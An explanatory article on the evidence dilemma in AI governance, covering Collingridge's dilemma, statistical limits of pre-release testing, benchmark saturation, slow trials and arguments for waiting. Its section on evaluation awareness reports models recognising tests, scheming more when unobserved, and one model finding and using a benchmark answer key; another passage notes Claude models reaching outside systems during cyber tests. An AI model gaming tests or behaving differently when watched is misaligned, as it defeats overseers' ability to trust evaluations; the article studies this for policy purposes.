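# The evidence dilemma in AI governance: deciding on rules before the risks are known

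## What the evidence dilemma is and where the idea comes from

The evidence dilemma in artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the choice governments face between regulating advanced AI on limited evidence and waiting for better evidence that may come too late. To regulate well, they need to know what harm AI does and how, but much of that knowledge comes only after the systems are in wide use, when changing course is harder.

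In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly had created the year before, presented the dilemma to governments as a problem of timing. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) says that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make ...". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, describes risks on both sides. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Someone who read only the UN wording could conclude that acting early carries no risk. The two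 documents are also not independent of each other, because the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the Panel.

The name seems to come from the first full edition of the Report, published in January 2025, which the UK government describes as the work of 100 AI experts. Kris Yotam's wiki article *International AI Safety Report* attributes the phrase to that edition, where the worry about early action was again that it might prove ineffective. Someone may have used the phrase earlier, since the two words are easy to put together, but later policy writing credits it to the Report. The problem had been raised before it had this name. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) left policymakers to judge how much caution to show towards risks that "remain ambiguous".

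### Frontier AI and its deployment

The dilemma mostly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing computer code or answering questions in medicine. Because "frontier" is a relative term, the models it covers keep changing, and a study of last year's frontier models may describe ones that no longer count as frontier.

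Few organisations can build such models. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, develop almost all of the leading ones. The United Nations panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise even to assess a frontier model.

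Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that developed it, for instance to write software or help with research. Public deployment is use by customers, and it can come much later. Some developers now hold back models that exceed the risk limits they have set for themselves, so a model may be doing work and posing real risks while nobody outside the company has used it. A regulator who begins oversight only at public release misses this earlier period.

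### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The argument behind the evidence dilemma is four decades older than frontier AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy at the University of Aston, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the central passage. While a technology is young, society can still control it but faces an information problem, because it knows too little about the harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are apparent, the problem becomes one of power, because "control has become costly and slow".

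The motor car shows the information problem. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, names the history of the automobile among the cases on which Collingridge built his argument. In October 1905 the British trade paper Commercial Motor printed extracts from a list of topics compiled by an officer of the Automobile Club. According to the article, *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905), the dust that cars raised was the chief cause of public feeling against them. A government that wanted to regulate early would have regulated dust, because that was what people saw on the roads. Nobody could yet observe the exhaust of millions of cars.

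Collingridge illustrated the power problem with energy supply, in a chapter on what he called the "hedging circle". Planners see a shortage as the worst mistake they could make, so they err towards high forecasts of demand and build large central power stations to meet them. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast comes true, and the next round of expansion again looks safer than small-scale generation or efficiency. By then, a critic may have good information but no easy way to act on it, because the system's growth keeps confirming the assumptions behind it.

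Collingridge called this condition entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, explain it as a web of technologies that have come to depend on one another, which keeps development on a fixed path. Parson puts more emphasis on the groups that form around a technology and resist control because they have an interest in its continuing. Collingridge also blamed competition between firms or states. Rivals can become so sure of what the future looks like that they compete only over who gets there first and stop exploring alternatives. That description fits the present AI industry.

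Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies and decisions that stay easy to correct, rather than to seek better forecasts. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can know that cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice was wrong. He wanted to keep several technical options alive at once, and he favoured many small units over a few large ones and systems in which mistakes come to light quickly and do little damage in the meantime. From cases such as nuclear power, high-rise building and the US space shuttle, he drew four warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Choosing flexibility means giving up the economies of scale that the inflexible technology would have brought.

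Frontier AI does badly on some of these tests. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, which are among the most capital-intensive and specialised kinds of infrastructure. It does better on others, depending on how a company releases its models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can quickly change or withdraw it, although customers may by then depend on it. But no one can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, once copies have spread. Entrenchment in AI is therefore partly a matter of choice. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) similarly treats the dilemma as a result of human decisions and institutions rather than a fixed law.

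Liebert and Schmidt criticize Collingridge's remedy. They suspect that anyone who applied his criteria strictly might develop no new technologies, and they complain that he never says precisely what counts as "early" and "late". That vagueness is a problem for AI, where a new model may be weeks old while the industry that makes it already serves over a billion people a week. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to share in decisions about it, and even to hold a veto, but did not explain how to identify them or how they would prevail against powerful interests.

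Past regulation has also been more successful than the starkest version of the dilemma would suggest. Parson reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds considerable success, concentrated in certain kinds of case. Regulators do well when a new technology causes harm through a familiar mechanism, as with a new engine that still burns fuel, because chemists know what combustion emits. They can also do well with complex systems such as aviation, where a small number of competent operators can build in several layers of protection. They struggle with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI fits that last description very well. But some AI risks, such as fraud and cyberattack, have mechanisms that police and security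 engineers already know, so the dilemma should be most severe for unfamiliar risks, such as a system that escapes its operators' control. Parson also counts regulation that lags and then catches up as a success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime.

### The pacing problem

People often mention Collingridge's dilemma together with the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Larry Downes popularized the idea in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), and Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, treats the two as descriptions of the same timing issue, with cryptocurrencies as its example. The two problems overlap, but either can occur without the other. A slow-moving technology may still become entrenched before anyone understands it, as the power stations did. A legislature with complete knowledge of today's AI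 would still have a pacing problem if its law took effect after the systems had changed.

According to the United Nations panel, the web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million in two months. The panel also cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that trend holds and a law takes two years from first draft to entry into force, systems will by then be able to complete tasks between 11 and 64 times as long as those the drafters had in mind. A rule written around the abilities of one generation of models can therefore be out of date by the time it takes effect. Whether longer tasks mean more harm is a separate and contested question.

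### Three claims under one name

When people say that the evidence about AI comes too late, they may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

They may mean that the evidence does not exist, because nobody has observed the harm or run the experiment that would settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had no proof that the models were either dangerous or safe. More disclosure would not have helped much, because nobody had the answer. Finding it would have required research or waiting to see whether the models caused harm.

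In other cases the evidence exists, but the people who need it don't have it. A developer may have months of records from internal deployment that no government has seen. The UN panel describes most states as dependent on systems that they cannot inspect or audit. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds that several recent books on governing technology share a related complaint about the mismatch between those who have leverage over AI and those who have an interest in governing it. Collingridge knew of a similar problem with environmental lead. In the 1930s one scientist, Kehoe, so dominated the field that his findings set a threshold for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. Such cases don't strictly involve a dilemma of timing, because a duty to disclose or money for independent research could get the evidence to those who need it without waiting for more harm.

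The remaining possibility is that everyone has the evidence, but it comes too late to use. If researchers find a dangerous ability in an open-weight model a month after its release, the finding may be solid and public but change little, because people have already downloaded copies. The useful remedies in this case keep decisions reversible or give officials the power to act quickly.

Official statements switch between these meanings. The Panel's report says the evidence does not "exist" in time, while the United Nations (2026) press release announcing the report says it is not "clear" in time. The second claim is weaker, because there may already be plenty of unclear evidence. An argument for waiting may be sound when the evidence does not exist and research is about to produce it, but unsound when a company already has the evidence and could share it now.

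### False alarms and missed warnings

A government facing uncertain evidence can restrict something harmless (a false alarm) or fail to restrict something harmful (a missed warning). With the same evidence, it can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If it requires less proof before acting, it will stop more harmful products but also more harmless ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors, which makes waiting attractive despite its risks.

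The history of leaded petrol shows that getting evidence early does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Kovarik recounts in *ETHYL* that public health scientists, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale, objected to the additive in the 1920s, after workers had died at refineries, and called for safer alternatives. General Motors and Standard Oil replied that the lead was dangerous only in concentrated form. The US Public Health Service appointed a committee, which did not investigate the alternatives. Leaded petrol stayed in use for about a hundred years, and Sutton records in *Chemistry World* that the campaign against it lasted almost as long.

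False alarms are harder to identify, even afterwards. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma, and Parson argues that its actual harms have fallen far short of what people feared in the 1970s. Parson puts the projected deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at about 4,000, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. But he credits the safety record partly to redundant protection and to wide recognition that the risk needed control. If the fear helped to produce these precautions, the limited harm does not show that the fear was a false alarm. Similarly, if regulators adopt an AI rule to prevent a harm that never occurs, it will be hard to tell whether the rule prevented the harm or the risk was overstated.

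The International AI Safety Report raises a slightly different concern about acting too early. A government may be right about a danger and still choose a rule that does nothing about it. It then pays for the rule, remains exposed to the danger, and may find the rule hard to repeal, since regulations, like technologies, gain supporters who want to keep them.

People disagree about how to respond to the dilemma. Some want governments to wait until harm is shown, so that they regulate what AI does rather than what people imagine it might do. Others want governments to act before there is proof, citing the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of full proof is no reason to delay action against serious harm. Supporters of staged release would open a system to users step by step, with a review before each wider step. They would also use "if-then" commitments, which are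 promises to take a stated protective measure if a model reaches a stated threshold. Evidence-seeking laws would require developers to test their models, disclose the results and report incidents, so that risks become visible sooner. International bodies such as the UN panel assess the evidence jointly for the many governments that cannot do so alone.

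## Why evidence about AI risks arrives late

Developers usually test a frontier model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before releasing it, a step called pre-deployment evaluation. The results carry over only partly to real use, so governments still lack some of the evidence they need when the model reaches the public, and the studies that could fill the gaps are slow.

### Rare harms need many trials

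A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a model causes some harm with probability p in each conversation, and testers run n independent conversations without seeing it. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that still fits a clean run at the usual 95% confidence level, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean conversations, testers can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000.

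A harm that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 test conversations (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000). It would occur about 1,000 times in a billion real conversations, and with over a billion people using chatbots every week, a billion conversations may take only days. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm even once before release, testers would need to run about three million conversations and check them all.

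Developers can easily miss rare failures if they run too few tests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a developer with only 10,000 runs would have had roughly an 80% chance of finding no such incidents.

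The arithmetic assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. Testers often choose prompts that are likely to go wrong, so 10,000 tests may uncover failures that 10,000 ordinary conversations would miss. But the failure rate in such tests no longer estimates the rate that users will encounter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model it released that September, gives this warning about its own figures.

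Developers might also be able to predict rare behaviour from smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 will almost certainly refuse in a single trial, but the prompt still has a 0.1% chance of success. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimate this probability for every test prompt and keep the ten highest values. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. They then extend the line to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to succeed.

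They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, some as small as 100 prompts, that figure was 72%. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

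This method only partly overcomes the limit set by the rule of three. A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a safety decision. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion conversations takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but checking would cost too much. Their test prompts and "deployment" prompts also came from the same source, while real attackers change their approach when one fails. And the method works only for harms that someone has thought of and knows how to detect.

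### Harm depends on tools, users and setting

Most evaluations test a model under standard conditions, but the public uses it inside a product, with tools such as a web browser and instructions from the company that built the product. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in treating behaviour as a joint result of the model, the software around it and the context. Small changes in context can have large effects. The paper cites tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user phrased the input as a question.

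Users' knowledge matters too, as two biology experiments show. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on computer-based problems. Accuracy was about 5% for the internet-only group and over 17% for the group with models, who often came close to or beat human experts. (The paper's headline figure of "4.16×" is a ratio of odds; the ratio of accuracies is about 3.4.) *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in a physical laboratory, where the novices with language models completed the core work no more often than the others.

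Hong and colleagues' records suggest some reasons. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows hand technique better than text does. Anyone who had seen only the computer results would probably have overestimated how much these models helped a beginner in the laboratory. The laboratory result does not apply to everyone, however, since a trained biologist can spot the errors and ask better questions.

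Testing a model on its own can also make it look more dangerous than the product. OpenAI, for example, runs its main safety tests without the additional filters that protect the public version. But a customer may connect the model to tools that no tester tried. Developers can reduce this uncertainty with more realistic trials, but they cannot test every way that millions of people will use the model.

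### Benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that lets researchers compare models. It becomes much less informative once it is saturated, meaning that the leading models all score about the same near the top. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index, e^(−R²), approaches 1 when the gap is small relative to its uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

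"Nearly half" is a rough indication, because the count depends heavily on how one measures the noise. The index treats a benchmark with n questions as though it had only √n, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 10,000 questions. The index is then about 0.78, which counts as high saturation, but it would be practically zero if the formula used all 10,000. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full question counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories, although the ranking from least to most saturated changed little.

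Saturation seems to be somewhat more common among older benchmarks. About 43% of those less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less prone to saturation. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support a conclusion.

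When a model saturates a test of dangerous abilities, its perfect score gives evaluators only a lower bound on those abilities. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test the model found and used two previously unknown flaws, an ability that the older benchmark could not have shown.

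Safety tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in text that the model will read, because recent models scored at or near the maximum. On a related test, Astra now scores 99.99%. That is still one failure in 10,000, and by the rule of three, distinguishing this rate from one in a million would take a much larger test. Developers can write harder tests, but this takes time and makes it harder to compare models over time. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, so a regulator may have no continuous series of scores showing whether models are getting safer.

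### Models can recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result may not hold after release. This can happen without the model being conscious. As Vishwarupe and colleagues put it, the test setting has become one of the inputs that shape behaviour, whatever the mechanism.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They assembled 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models which came from evaluations and which from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination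 gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which reports those figures, describes a similar study with newer models. Twelve models judged 746 transcripts and scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three company families tested, the newest model scored highest. The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 since Needham's study can't be read as progress, because both the transcripts and the questions had changed. Li and colleagues also found that judges were biased towards seeing transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores.

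Both studies used direct questions, which show what models can recognise when prompted. It is harder to measure whether models notice a test unprompted. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite findings from Anthropic, whose researchers found signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity in about 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Reading what a model writes may therefore miss much of this recognition. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that stated awareness is significantly higher than in earlier models.

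A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the result only if it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it can comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. When the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, covert misbehaviour increased, and when they inserted reasoning about being in a test, it decreased. Observational evidence is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The scenarios may explain the difference, because an obviously dangerous request is both easier to refuse and more likely to look like a test. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation where the right answer might be to refuse, but then poured the liquid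 as asked. *SayDo* concludes that awareness did not systematically influence outcomes.

A model that recognizes a test can also score higher than its abilities warrant. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, had inferred which benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it.

In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and so passes a safety limit of 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often when nothing looks like a test, its rate in real use is 25%. More test runs of the same kind would only make the 5% estimate more precise. To detect the difference, evaluators need to know how the model behaves in real use, or in conditions it cannot tell apart from real use.

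Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness grows predictably as models get larger. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that it does, based on 15 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models and found that the signal sometimes fell as size increased within a family. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, since the earlier paper excluded the Qwen family for showing anomalous patterns and Manek included it. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models, so neither is a good basis for forecasting the next generation.

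Some developers now check how realistic their tests are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to ignore its safety rules. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but the report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

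### Developers hold the records

The Beam comparison needs records of real use, so only a company with customers can make it. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor in a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, had 333 transcripts of real use, gathered from public sources. They warn that these are unlikely to match any company's actual traffic.

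Outsiders often cannot see how a model reached its answer. *SayDo* could not draw firm conclusions about evaluation awareness in OpenAI's models because they returned their reasoning too rarely. For Claude, it had only summaries of the reasoning. Researchers who want to examine a model's internal activity, as Anthropic did, need the developer's permission if the model is closed.

Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping some of this private. User conversations may contain medical or business secrets, and a published test may end up in the next model's training data. But this secrecy leaves outsiders dependent on the company to check its own work. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. It rightly disclosed the correction, but a regulator relying on the original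 figures would have had little reason to doubt them in the meantime.

Because the evidence already exists, voluntary access or a legal duty to disclose could shorten this delay without any new research.

### Careful studies take longer than model generations

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public experiment of its kind, and it shows how long good evidence can take. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and received no protocols. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant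 was in.

Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the success rate ranges from a fall of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, raising that chance to 90% would take roughly 870 participants, nearly six times as many as the trial had.

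Other measurements suggest some benefit. In growing cells, 69% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also did better at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help or none, and that a very large effect is unlikely.

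The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the trial's first session. More advanced models had become available even during the trial. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, then received GPT-5 in the 28th session and Claude Opus 4.1 in the 35th. Anthropic (2026) issued the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the paper, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. By then the trial was still good evidence about 2025, but anyone applying it to current models had to guess how much had changed. Hong and colleagues advise against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them improve.

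The laboratory sessions took only 57 days of the eight months, and another 180 days passed between the last session and publication. The results had to be analysed, and an advisory board had to consider whether publishing them was safe. A standing team with the facilities and statistical methods already in place could probably report much sooner, and could repeat the trial when important new models appear. A trial of this design would still need weeks of laboratory work because the cells take time to grow.

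### Social effects build up slowly

Some harms do not occur at a single moment that a tester could observe. The UN panel links sycophantic AI to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Such cases may indicate a serious problem, but they do not establish how large it is, because among a billion users many would have had a crisis anyway.

Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a mental health crisis in a given year, and that using a chatbot raises the risk by a tenth. Among a billion users, that would mean 100,000 additional crises a year. To detect the increase reliably, researchers would have to follow about 1.6 million users and as many comparable people who did not use chatbots. Finding the second group could be harder than paying for the study. People who confide in a chatbot may be lonelier to begin with than those who don't, and once nearly everyone uses one, few non-users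 are left.

Pre-deployment evaluation is of limited help. OpenAI uses difficult conversations from real use to test whether its models encourage emotional reliance in teenagers, but it warns that the scores do not estimate how often problems occur. Testers can see whether a model responds badly in a conversation, but they cannot see in advance how a year of such conversations affects a person.

Effects on employment may take longer still to appear. The UN panel notes that over 60% of the jobs that existed in 2018 were new compared with 1945. A study of postwar technology's effect on work after only a few years would have counted the jobs already lost but missed most of the new jobs still to come. Economists also have to separate the effect of AI from simultaneous changes in interest rates, trade and ordinary business decisions. Better statistics would help them do this sooner, but can't measure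 changes that haven't happened yet.

### Which delays money and access could shorten

Funding would help most with benchmarks that have become too easy and studies that take too long. Funders could pay for larger and harder tests, and for laboratories to repeat the same trial with each generation of models. They could also fund more trials with real users and tools, which would reveal some of the harms missed by testing a model alone. Access to company records would let people outside the company see evidence that already exists. They could then compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, which is the most direct check on evaluation awareness. They could also base forecasts of rare failures on real users' prompts.

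Only use at scale can show a government how attackers will adapt to a new model, what uses customers will find for it, and how years of living with it will affect people and their work. The wait for this evidence varies widely. If people have a billion conversations a week with a model, a harm that arises in one in a million of them could occur a thousand times in a week, and could be detected within days if someone is looking for it. An effect on careers may take a decade to become clear, however many people use the model.

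## The case for waiting until harm is shown

Supporters of waiting would let companies release AI systems by default and have governments add restrictions only once there is evidence of harm, not on the basis of predictions alone. Few of them want no law at all in the meantime, and laws against fraud, discrimination and negligence already cover people who use AI.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the best-known general argument for waiting in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone can make a compelling case that a particular one will do serious harm, and that governments can deal with other problems as they arise. This puts the burden of proof on the critic instead of the inventor. His model is the commercial internet, which the United States allowed to grow in the 1990s without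 licences and with little liability for what users posted. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) describes "technology first, then regulation" as the received wisdom of Western technology policy, with nuclear technology and human cloning among the few exceptions.

Politicians and investors have applied the idea to AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises the position and collects several statements of it. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

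The US federal government also gives competition as a reason for waiting. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that AI was too important to burden with bureaucracy at such an early stage, and described it as a race that America had to win. On this view, even a well-aimed rule may do more harm than good if a rival country does without it. In an executive order that December, the administration objected to state AI laws, partly because start-ups would struggle to comply with fifty different sets of rules.

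The case for waiting has five main premises:

1. Early rules tend to aim at the wrong target, because nobody yet knows which uses will do harm.
2. They are hard to repeal.
3. They favour established companies, which can best afford to comply.
4. Most harms appear first in a small form that people can still correct.
5. Until new rules arrive, the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful.

Even if early rules are as bad as the argument supposes, waiting is better only if harms usually start small and something restrains companies in the meantime.

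### What early rules get wrong

The European Union's AI Act shows how lawmakers can draft rules that fit a technology poorly. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, with duties that depended mostly on a system's purpose. ChatGPT, which has no single purpose, appeared in November 2022, while the bill was still under negotiation. As Kretschmer and colleagues recount, the member states then proposed a new category for "general purpose AI" and the European Parliament another for "foundation models". The Commission's draft also required the data behind high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". Kretschmer and colleagues object that developers can't identify the errors in a dataset unless they already know the truth, and that even perfect data become outdated as the world changes. The final Act requires error-free data only "to the best extent possible". Lawmakers can evidently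 correct some mistakes before a law takes effect, but a quicker legislature would have passed the original version.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give further examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. A law may label all AI in insurance "high-risk", even though one insurer uses it to decide claims and another to read scanned forms. A law that distinguishes only between fully automated decisions and all others gives companies no reason to develop better kinds of human oversight.

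In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the same pair use encryption to illustrate how hard it is to repeal a rule. The US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages, so it restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example shows that a mistaken rule can last for years, though governments can reverse it.

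Regulation can favor established companies partly because a fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying with a rule costs $2 million, a company with $100 billion in revenue spends 0.002% of it, while a start-up with $5 million spends 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that licensing could leave most products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw would affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. These objections are weaker against a rule that applies only to developers of the largest and most expensive models, since few start-ups can build those.

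### Slow adoption and speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed argument for expecting harms to start small. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. New AI methods may appear quickly, but companies still have to turn them into products, and people have to change how they work. Electric power did not noticeably raise productivity until nearly 40 years after the first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, though usage has grown since.

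Advocates of waiting argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis, made by the American company Epic, looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis that doctors had already found. Self-driving cars went through two decades of gradual road testing, and the company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo after losing its licence. In cases like these, people noticed the failure and could act on it before the technology was everywhere.

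Social media is an exception in their own essay. People have blamed its recommendation algorithms for many harms, but researchers still dispute how much the algorithms caused, and regulators have been slow to act. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, warns that a reactive approach to AI could repeat the mistake that left social media and search engines unregulated for decades. Social media also spread through small, separate choices by individuals, without the cautious institutional buyers that slow the adoption of medical software.

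Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that deliberate attacks are another exception, because an attacker does not have to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganise itself. They propose building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They want laboratories that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and they want schools, hospitals and power companies to get help finding flaws in their computer systems. They think restricting the models themselves would gain only months, because open-weight models soon match the leading closed ones, but they accept that a few months could be useful if defenders used them to prepare.

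Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk that a powerful AI system will act catastrophically against its makers' intentions "speculative", meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more observations settled the question. They say nobody has similar past events or a precise model from which to calculate a probability for AI, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

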